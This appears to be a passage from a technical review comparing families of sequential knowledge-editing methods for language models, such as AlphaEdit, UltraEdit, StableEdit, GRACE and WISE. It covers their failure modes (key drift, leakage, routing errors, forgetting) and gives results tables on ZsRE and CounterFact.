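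In the earlier example, where C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and the edited key is (1, 1), the average squared leak to ordinary keys is 0.99 times the squared length of the value shift. If edits to lower layers then turn the ordinary keys until they use both directions equally, the true C has 50 in both diagonal entries. An update based on the old C would still put nearly all of the change in the second direction, so the leak would be 49 times the squared length of the value shift. Recalculating C would reduce this to 25 times. The outdated C therefore accounts for about half of the leak, and the rest is unavoidable once the keys have drifted.

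Wu separates the drift of the keys from the change in the weights. If K₀ and Kₙ hold the keys for the same texts before and after n edits, the layer's outputs change by

WₙKₙ − W₀K₀ = (Wₙ − W₀)K₀ + Wₙ(Kₙ − K₀).

The first term is the effect of new weights on the old keys, and it is the only term that AlphaEdit's projection limits. The leakage measure in *BetaEdit* also captures only this term, because Liu and colleagues calculate it with the original keys. BetaEdit's periodic projector updates don't correct for drift either, because they keep the original K₀. The second term is the effect of key drift. It contains the edited matrix Wₙ, so a matrix that has grown can amplify even a small drift.

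*FedAlphaEdit* measures this mismatch most directly, by comparing two ways of making 5,000 CounterFact edits to five layers of GPT-2 XL. In one, a single editor makes all the edits at once. In the other, ten parties each make 500 edits on separate copies of the model, and a formula combines their updates. The two methods would give identical results if the keys were the same in every copy, but the updates differed by the 45% mentioned earlier because the statistics of the edited facts' keys differed by 19% on average. When the editors changed a single layer, these statistics differed by only 0.6%.

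Despite this mismatch, edit success was only 2.4 points lower with the combined updates (94.7 against 97.1), and locality was slightly higher. The comparison doesn't involve C itself, so it doesn't measure how outdated C becomes over a long sequence. But it suggests that an editor can still work well despite fairly large errors in its key statistics.

C depends on the keys' directions as well as their lengths, so the stable key lengths that Liu and colleagues observed in *Norm Anchors* don't show that C stays accurate. In the example with 100 and 1 on the diagonal, turning a key from the first direction to the second leaves its length unchanged but multiplies its whitened length by ten. A better test would be to recalculate C from the edited model every few hundred edits and check whether MEMIT and AlphaEdit last longer.

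Outdated statistics can't explain the decline under ROME, because editing a single layer leaves the keys entering it unchanged. But even the corrected version of ROME damaged neighboring facts over a long series of edits.

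## How families of editing methods differ in their decline

Most of the evidence so far comes from locate-then-edit methods, which all add similar updates to a few matrices. Other methods calculate their updates differently or leave the original weights unchanged, so they avoid some of the proposed causes of decline but not others. If those causes are real, the families should fail in different ways.

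In *Knowledge Decoupling via Orthogonal Projection for Lifelong Editing of Large Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) edited Llama-2-7B with ZsRE facts, one at a time. Fine-tuning a single layer hurt locality most. Locality fell from 96% after one edit to 23% after 100, while edit success fell from 57% to 30%. MEND's edit success dropped from 95% to 26% within ten edits and reached zero by 100. WISE kept perfect locality through 1,000 edits, but its edit success fell from 98% to 77%. GRACE kept both its edits and its locality, but it answered only 8% of paraphrases correctly, even after a single edit.

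The table shows these results alongside longer runs from *More Edits, More Stable* (rows with 100 edits per step) and from Liu and colleagues (rows with about 20,000 single edits). "Top" marks the stricter measure of success, which requires the edited answer to be the model's top prediction, and "preference" marks CounterFact's looser measure. Xu and colleagues define locality as unchanged behavior, so an unedited model scores 100. The other two studies measure locality by counting correct answers to unrelated questions.

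| Editor | Model | Dataset | Edits | Edits per step | Metric | Success / generalization / locality | Locality before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one layer | Llama-2-7B | ZsRE | 1,000 | 1 | Top | 19 / 16 / 3 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | Llama-2-7B | ZsRE | 1,000 | 1 | Top | 76 / 69 / 8 | 100 |
| GRACE | Llama-2-7B | ZsRE | 1,000 | 1 | Top | 97 / 8 / 100 | 100 |
| WISE | Llama-2-7B | ZsRE | 1,000 | 1 | Top | 77 / 72 / 100 | 100 |
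| Fine-tuning | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ZsRE | 20,000 | 100 | Top | 18.5 / 18.1 / 5.0 | 38.9 |
| MALMEN | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ZsRE | 20,000 | 100 | Top | 3.9 / 3.1 / 0.3 | 38.9 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ZsRE | 20,000 | 100 | Top | 86.1 / 81.2 / 26.3 | 38.9 |
| RLEdit | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ZsRE | 20,000 | 100 | Top | 91.1 / 89.6 / 41.4 | 38.9 |
| UltraEdit | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ZsRE | 20,000 | 100 | Top | 90.1 / 87.4 / 49.5 | 38.9 |
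| StableEdit | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ZsRE | 20,000 | 100 | Top | 90.6 / 88.4 / 48.2 | 38.9 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B | ZsRE | 19,086 | 1 | Top | 22.3 / 20.3 / 1.6 | 32.1 |
| RLEdit | Llama-3-8B | ZsRE | 19,086 | 1 | Top | 81.6 / 78.8 / 27.0 | 32.1 |
| UltraEdit | Llama-3-8B | ZsRE | 19,086 | 1 | Top | 77.6 / 75.2 / 50.3 | 32.1 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B | CounterFact | 20,877 | 1 | Preference | 66.3 / 58.8 / 50.0 | 89.8 |
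| RLEdit | Llama-3-8B | CounterFact | 20,877 | 1 | Preference | 65.4 / 49.2 / 47.9 | 89.8 |
| UltraEdit | Llama-3-8B | CounterFact | 20,877 | 1 | Preference | 60.1 / 52.9 / 43.9 | 89.8 |

Rows from different setups can't be ranked against each other. On Llama-3, AlphaEdit had 86% edit success on ZsRE in batches of 100 but 22% with single edits. On Qwen2.5-7B, it had 16% in batches and 97% with single edits, so batch size alone can't explain the differences. The batched runs used the Instruct versions of both models, and the two studies may also differ in software and settings. Anand's AlphaEdit run, which ended in a collapsed model, also used the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B.

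### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the new answer by gradient descent on the weights. For one token, a gradient step changes a matrix by −ηgkᵀ, where k is the key, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, and η is the learning rate. The output for another key k′ changes by −η(k · k′)g. This is the same kind of leakage as in ROME, but without C⁻¹ to protect common keys. In the earlier example with the edited key (1, 1), the leak to the common key rises from about 1% of the shift to half. Plain fine-tuning also has no term that protects old facts or earlier edits, so later steps can overwrite both.

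LoRA freezes the original weight matrix during training and learns the change to it as a product of two small matrices. If these have rank 8, the total change has rank at most 8, however many edits it learns. Thousands of edits in a single LoRA module then have to share at most eight output directions, which makes it hard to keep their value shifts distinct. Giving each edit its own module would avoid this limit, but adding all the modules to the weights would bring back the interference between edits.

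Fine-tuning results depend heavily on the settings. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier data. This kept 76% of 1,000 edits, but locality was only 2% after the first edit. Accumulation can't explain damage from a single edit, so overly large steps are a more likely cause. In Anand's LoRA experiments, Mistral collapsed under the aggressive setting but not the gentle one.

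Settings that work for one edit may also be wrong for a sequence. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* tests how well models learn to recognize dishes, instruments and other cultural concepts from photographs. The researchers chose learning rates by their results on single edits and kept them for the sequences. Fine-tuning the last language layer of Qwen3-VL corrected every error when edits were made one at a time, but performance fell to nearly zero by 250 edits in sequence.

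The decline also depends on which module is edited. Fine-tuning the connector that passes image features to the language model left text-only answers unchanged, because text-only prompts bypass it, but damaged answers about unrelated images more than any other method did. In audio models, Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning the equivalent connector gave more robust and balanced results than editing the language model.

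### Editors that normalize gradients by running statistics

UltraEdit, RLEdit and MALMEN also start from gradients, but they rescale them before changing the weights. *More Edits, More Stable* calls this step lifelong normalization. UltraEdit works as follows:

1. For each fact in a batch, it records the key h that enters the edited matrix and the gradient g of the loss with respect to the matrix's output.
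2. It updates a running mean of all gradients since the first edit, mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + (nₜ/Nₜ)(ḡₜ − mₜ₋₁). Here nₜ is the number of facts in the batch, Nₜ is the number so far, and ḡₜ is the batch's average gradient. It updates the standard deviation σₜ of each entry in a similar way.
3. It normalizes each gradient entry by entry, g̃ = (g − mₜ)/σₜ.
4. It sets the target shift for each key to −γ‖h̃‖²g̃, where γ is a small step size and h̃ is the key after the same kind of normalization.
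5. It finds the update Δ that minimizes ‖ΔH − V‖² + λ‖Δ‖², where the columns of H are the batch's keys and those of V are the target shifts.

MALMEN and RLEdit pass the normalized vectors through a hypernetwork, an auxiliary network that adjusts them, before solving a similar problem.

Subtracting the mean removes what all the gradients have in common. Suppose four gradients are (3, 1, 0), (3, −1, 0), (3, 0, 1) and (3, 0, −1). The cosine between the first and third is 0.9, so those two edits would push the output in nearly the same direction. Subtracting the mean, (3, 0, 0), from them leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are perpendicular. This step targets the alignment between shifts that makes displacement grow linearly with the number of edits, n, instead of as √n.

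UltraEdit divides by the standard deviation, which keeps the typical size of a normalized gradient constant. It also takes a single step instead of searching until the new answer is almost certain. Because the length of a shift no longer grows with the matrix, the overlong targets and norm feedback described earlier cannot arise in the same way.

### What happens without normalization

Edit success collapsed when normalization was removed from UltraEdit, RLEdit and MALMEN, but the models were not ruined. In the equivalent test with StableEdit, an editor that builds on UltraEdit, the edits barely changed Mistral-7B. It scored 39.13 for edit success, 38.18 for generalization and 41.61 for locality, compared with 39.14, 38.21 and 41.62 for the unedited model.

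The small size of the gradients probably explains this. Their largest variance in any direction was typically between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, or a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.001, so normalization enlarges a gradient at least 100 to 1,000 times. If the researchers removed normalization without changing the step size, the updates would have become far too small to store anything. A fairer test would raise the step size until the updates were as large as before and check whether the model still declined.

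The directions of the updates are better evidence because comparing them doesn't depend on the size of the updates. The cosine between consecutive updates to GPT-J stayed close to zero throughout 20,000 edits with normalization but moved well away from zero without it, which fits the claim that raw gradients share a common direction.

### Why earlier edits can help later ones

Under AlphaEdit, earlier edits take up room that later ones need. With running statistics, the researchers found that earlier edits helped later ones. Facts from the second half of a sequence scored higher when the editor had also made the first half of the edits than when it started from the middle. The researchers attribute this to early edits improving the estimates of the mean and spread.

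But the early edits also change the weights, and they might teach the model the format of the answers. This effect can be strong. On FEVER, a dataset of claims to be judged true or false, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's locality rose from 0.3% before editing to 69.2% after 20,000 edits with StableEdit. Preserving existing answers can't raise this score, so the model must have learned to answer in the expected form.

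To separate the two explanations, the researchers used 100 examples only to initialize StableEdit's statistics, without changing any weights. Scores after the full sequence differed by an average of 0.52 points from those with a normal warm-up. Warming up on medical facts rather than facts from the tested dataset also made little difference. Better statistics can therefore provide nearly all the benefit of a warm-up, although that benefit was small. In Mistral-7B, leaving out the warm-up lowered edit success only from 78.9 to 77.0.

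The theory behind this account splits each update into a part specific to the new facts and a part caused by error in the estimated mean. Under the paper's assumptions, that error shrinks roughly like (ln t)/t after t steps. The expected squared size of each update stays bounded, and updates for unrelated facts become perpendicular on average.

The theorem bounds each update but not their sum, and 10,000 perpendicular updates of equal size add up to a change 100 times as large as one update. Perpendicular updates also don't stop leakage, because a single edit with key h shifts the output for another key h′ in proportion to h · h′, and UltraEdit whitens neither key.

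The third limit is that the proof assumes facts come at random from one distribution and that the true mean gradient changes by an amount that shrinks faster than 1/t. Bounded updates guarantee only that this change is bounded, so the theorem doesn't establish that it shrinks fast enough. As support, the researchers show that the running mean changes less and less from step to step. But the running mean would settle down even if the true mean kept moving, because with equal batches, step 100 moves it only 1% of the way toward the new batch's average.

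### StableEdit and the results that qualify it

StableEdit extends UltraEdit with an initial warm-up, usually of 2,000 edits, and full whitening of the gradients, which removes correlations between entries as well as differences in their spread. In Mistral-7B, omitting the whitening lowered edit success on real-world facts from 78.9 to 75.1. UltraEdit, which has neither addition, scored 76.0, so the warm-up apparently did not help without the whitening.

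StableEdit's advantage is clearest over very long runs. On the real-world facts that Thede and colleagues collected, its edit success in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was lower than UltraEdit's after about 17,000 edits (69.0 against 73.4) but higher after 500,000 (69.2 against 62.7). StableEdit also kept five of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's GLUE scores close to their original values through 30,000 edits. UltraEdit and RLEdit largely preserved these scores too, but they fell quickly with the other editors.

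All of these runs used 100 edits per step. UltraEdit was weaker when Liu and colleagues made edits one at a time, as the comparison table shows. In Llama-3-8B, it scored below AlphaEdit on all three CounterFact measures, but the generated text had an entropy of 559, close to the unedited model's 569, so the model had not collapsed into repetition. The model retained more of its ZsRE edits with UltraEdit than with AlphaEdit, but fewer than with AlphaEdit plus norm anchoring, which reached 93.2.

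One possible reason is UltraEdit's formula. With 100 keys in a batch, the regression can account for overlaps among them and produce an update that suits them all, whereas a batch of one key has no overlaps to account for. The formula also has no term for earlier edits or ordinary text. Running UltraEdit on the same model and facts with batches of 1, 10 and 100 would test this explanation.

Normalization isn't enough either. MEND and MALMEN use it, but neither kept more than 4% of its ZsRE edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their hypernetworks don't learn to handle weights that keep changing during a sequence of edits. RLEdit trains its hypernetwork over whole sequences, so it learns from models that have already been edited many times.

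### Editors that choose layers for each edit

HiEdit extends RLEdit by choosing which layers to change. Wang and colleagues start from the idea that different facts depend on different layers, so changing the same layers every time does needless damage. One network uses the gradients from all candidate layers to score each layer, then selects the highest-scoring ones. A second network produces updates for those layers only.

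Both networks learn by reinforcement learning, which favors choices that earn a higher reward. The second network's reward falls if the model answers questions about the new fact or recent edits incorrectly, if its answers to unrelated questions change, or if the update is large. The layer-choosing network's reward is based on how much better the result is with the selected layers than with all of them, so it learns to find cases where changing fewer layers works better. HiEdit changed half of the candidate layers per edit and improved on RLEdit's performance by 8.48% on average.

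Changing fewer layers doesn't necessarily reduce interference. If each edit changes half of the layers, a given layer receives half as many updates over a sequence, but each update may need to be twice as large to have the same effect. Leaks that all point the same way would then add up to the same total, and leaks in random directions to about 1.4 times as much. HiEdit can therefore reduce interference only if it finds layers where a smaller change is enough. Comparing it with a version that picks half of the layers at random would show how much its choice of layers contributes.

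MEMOIR applies a similar idea to an added memory, writing each edit to a small set of entries that depends on the prompt. It also leaves the original weights unchanged, so we can't tell from its results how much selecting entries this way contributes.

### Editors that leave the original weights alone

GRACE stores a key and a learned value for each edit. When a new prompt produces a vector close enough to a stored key, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value. Otherwise, the model runs unchanged. The original weights can't deteriorate, but GRACE has to detect which prompts an edit applies to.

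GRACE applies a stored correction only when a new input very closely matches the edited one. In the vision-language study, it corrected 99.5% of Qwen3-VL-4B's single errors, but only 2.4% of the corrections carried over to a reworded question and 4.6% to another image of the same concept. Accepting looser matches would catch more paraphrases but also more prompts about other facts. GRACE's memory also grows by 12,288 numbers with each edit in this model, so after about 2,000 edits it is as large as the weight matrix it supplements.

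WISE instead stores all its edits in a copy of one weight matrix, so its memory doesn't grow in the same way. In the vision-language setup, each edit changes a random 20% of the copy's entries. After 1,000 edits, the average entry has changed 200 times, and edits can interfere in the copy as they would in the original. Xu and colleagues give an example from existing editors in which one edit set the answer to a question about Smith Mountain Dam to "Swan River", and the next set the answer to a similar question to "Smith River". When asked the first question again, the model answered "Smithan River".

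WISE also needs a router to direct each prompt to the copy or the original. The router compares how the two matrices respond to the prompt, and the editor has to train it with examples of unrelated prompts. A single edit to Qwen3-VL-4B reduced image locality to 38.4% when those examples contained only text, compared with 72.9% with image examples. The router can therefore fail long before the memory is full.

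Storing and routing can conflict, as results for KDE, the editor that Xu and colleagues propose, show. KDE also edits a copy, but it removes the part of each gradient that lies along the keys of earlier edits. After 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B, it scored 95% for success, 86% for generalization and 94% for locality. After 2,000 edits, success was only 70% and locality 79% if the router was trained throughout, compared with 93% and 89% without the router's training objective. Xu and colleagues therefore train both storage and routing at first, then only the storage of new facts.

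KDE's threshold may cause further trouble in longer runs. KDE sends a prompt to the copy if the two matrices' responses differ by at least the smallest difference found for any edited fact. A single edit with a small difference therefore lowers the threshold for all prompts, and such an edit becomes more likely as the sequence grows.

MELO stores edits in separate LoRA modules and activates them for matching prompts. In the SCAN experiments, it lost much of its locality within 1,000 edits. The original weights were unchanged, so the loss must have come from modules activating for the wrong prompts.

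### Forgetting or interference?

A low score at the end of a sequence can mean that the model lost its edits over time or that the editor never stored them properly. The vision-language study tries to separate these cases by comparing the final Qwen3-VL-4B model's scores on edits from the first and last quarters of the sequence.

| Method | Edit success, earliest → latest | Reworded question, earliest → latest | New image, earliest → latest |
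|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the connector | 8.8 → 53.6 | 6.7 → 43.2 | 2.7 → 5.6 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 19.2 → 54.4 | 16.0 → 39.2 | 10.4 → 35.2 |
| DPO | 16.8 → 56.8 | 16.8 → 44.0 | 15.3 → 34.7 |
| WISE, text-trained router | 29.6 → 24.8 | 28.0 → 26.0 | 20.8 → 25.6 |
| WISE, image-trained router | 29.6 → 31.2 | 32.0 → 28.7 | 26.4 → 28.0 |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer the correct answer over its original wrong one. With DPO and the two forms of fine-tuning, recent edits did far better than old ones, a pattern the researchers call forgetting. With WISE, old and recent edits did about equally badly, which the researchers consider consistent with interference among the accumulated edits.

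The study doesn't state how many edits this comparison covers. Every edit success score is a multiple of 0.8%, which would fit a total of 100 edits, scored in quarters of 25 and tested in five different orders. A total of 100 would also explain how fine-tuning could still score above 50% on recent edits when its performance was near zero after 250 edits.

The test shows whether the damage depends on an edit's age, but not what caused it. The pattern for fine-tuning fits almost any theory of forgetting, including interference between overlapping keys. For WISE, a router that sends prompts to the wrong matrix would lower the scores on both quarters equally, even without any interference in the copy.

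Xu and colleagues appear to contradict the vision-language study's result for WISE. When they retested its first 50 edits after 3,000 edits, success had dropped by 36% on average. But they compared the same edits at two times, while the vision-language study compared different edits at the same time. Both results would follow if a crowded memory made every edit less reliable, regardless of age.

To distinguish these cases, researchers need to test each edit immediately after making it and again later. Yang and colleagues do this for audio models, testing each of the first five edits in a sequence immediately and again after up to five more edits. No label appears in two edits of the same sequence, so later edits never directly contradict earlier ones. With an editor like WISE, researchers could also bypass the router and send every test prompt straight to the copy. If the edits came back,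 the problem would be in the router; otherwise, the copy itself would have lost them.

### Which causes each family avoids

The table matches each family to the proposed causes of decline. "Limits" doesn't mean that an editor removes a cause completely.

| Family | Avoids or limits | Still faces |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and LoRA | Large changes, if the settings are careful | Leakage along common keys, overwriting of earlier edits, drift |
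| AlphaEdit | Leakage along common keys, overwriting of earlier edits | Growth of the matrix, crowding, outdated key statistics |
| UltraEdit, StableEdit and RLEdit | Growing updates, shifts in a shared direction | Leakage between overlapping keys, slow growth of the total change |
| HiEdit | The same causes as RLEdit, plus needless changes to some layers | Interference in layers that many edits use |
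| GRACE | All damage to the original weights | Poor generalization, a growing store |
| WISE and MELO | Damage to the original weights | Routing errors and, in WISE, interference inside the copy |

UltraEdit has no term that protects existing keys or the main directions of the matrix, yet models edited with it largely kept their GLUE scores through 30,000 edits. Explicit protection may therefore be unnecessary if updates stay small and point in different directions. With WISE, edits deteriorate even though the original matrix stays intact and locality remains near 100% on ZsRE, so a model can lose its edits without losing its general knowledge.
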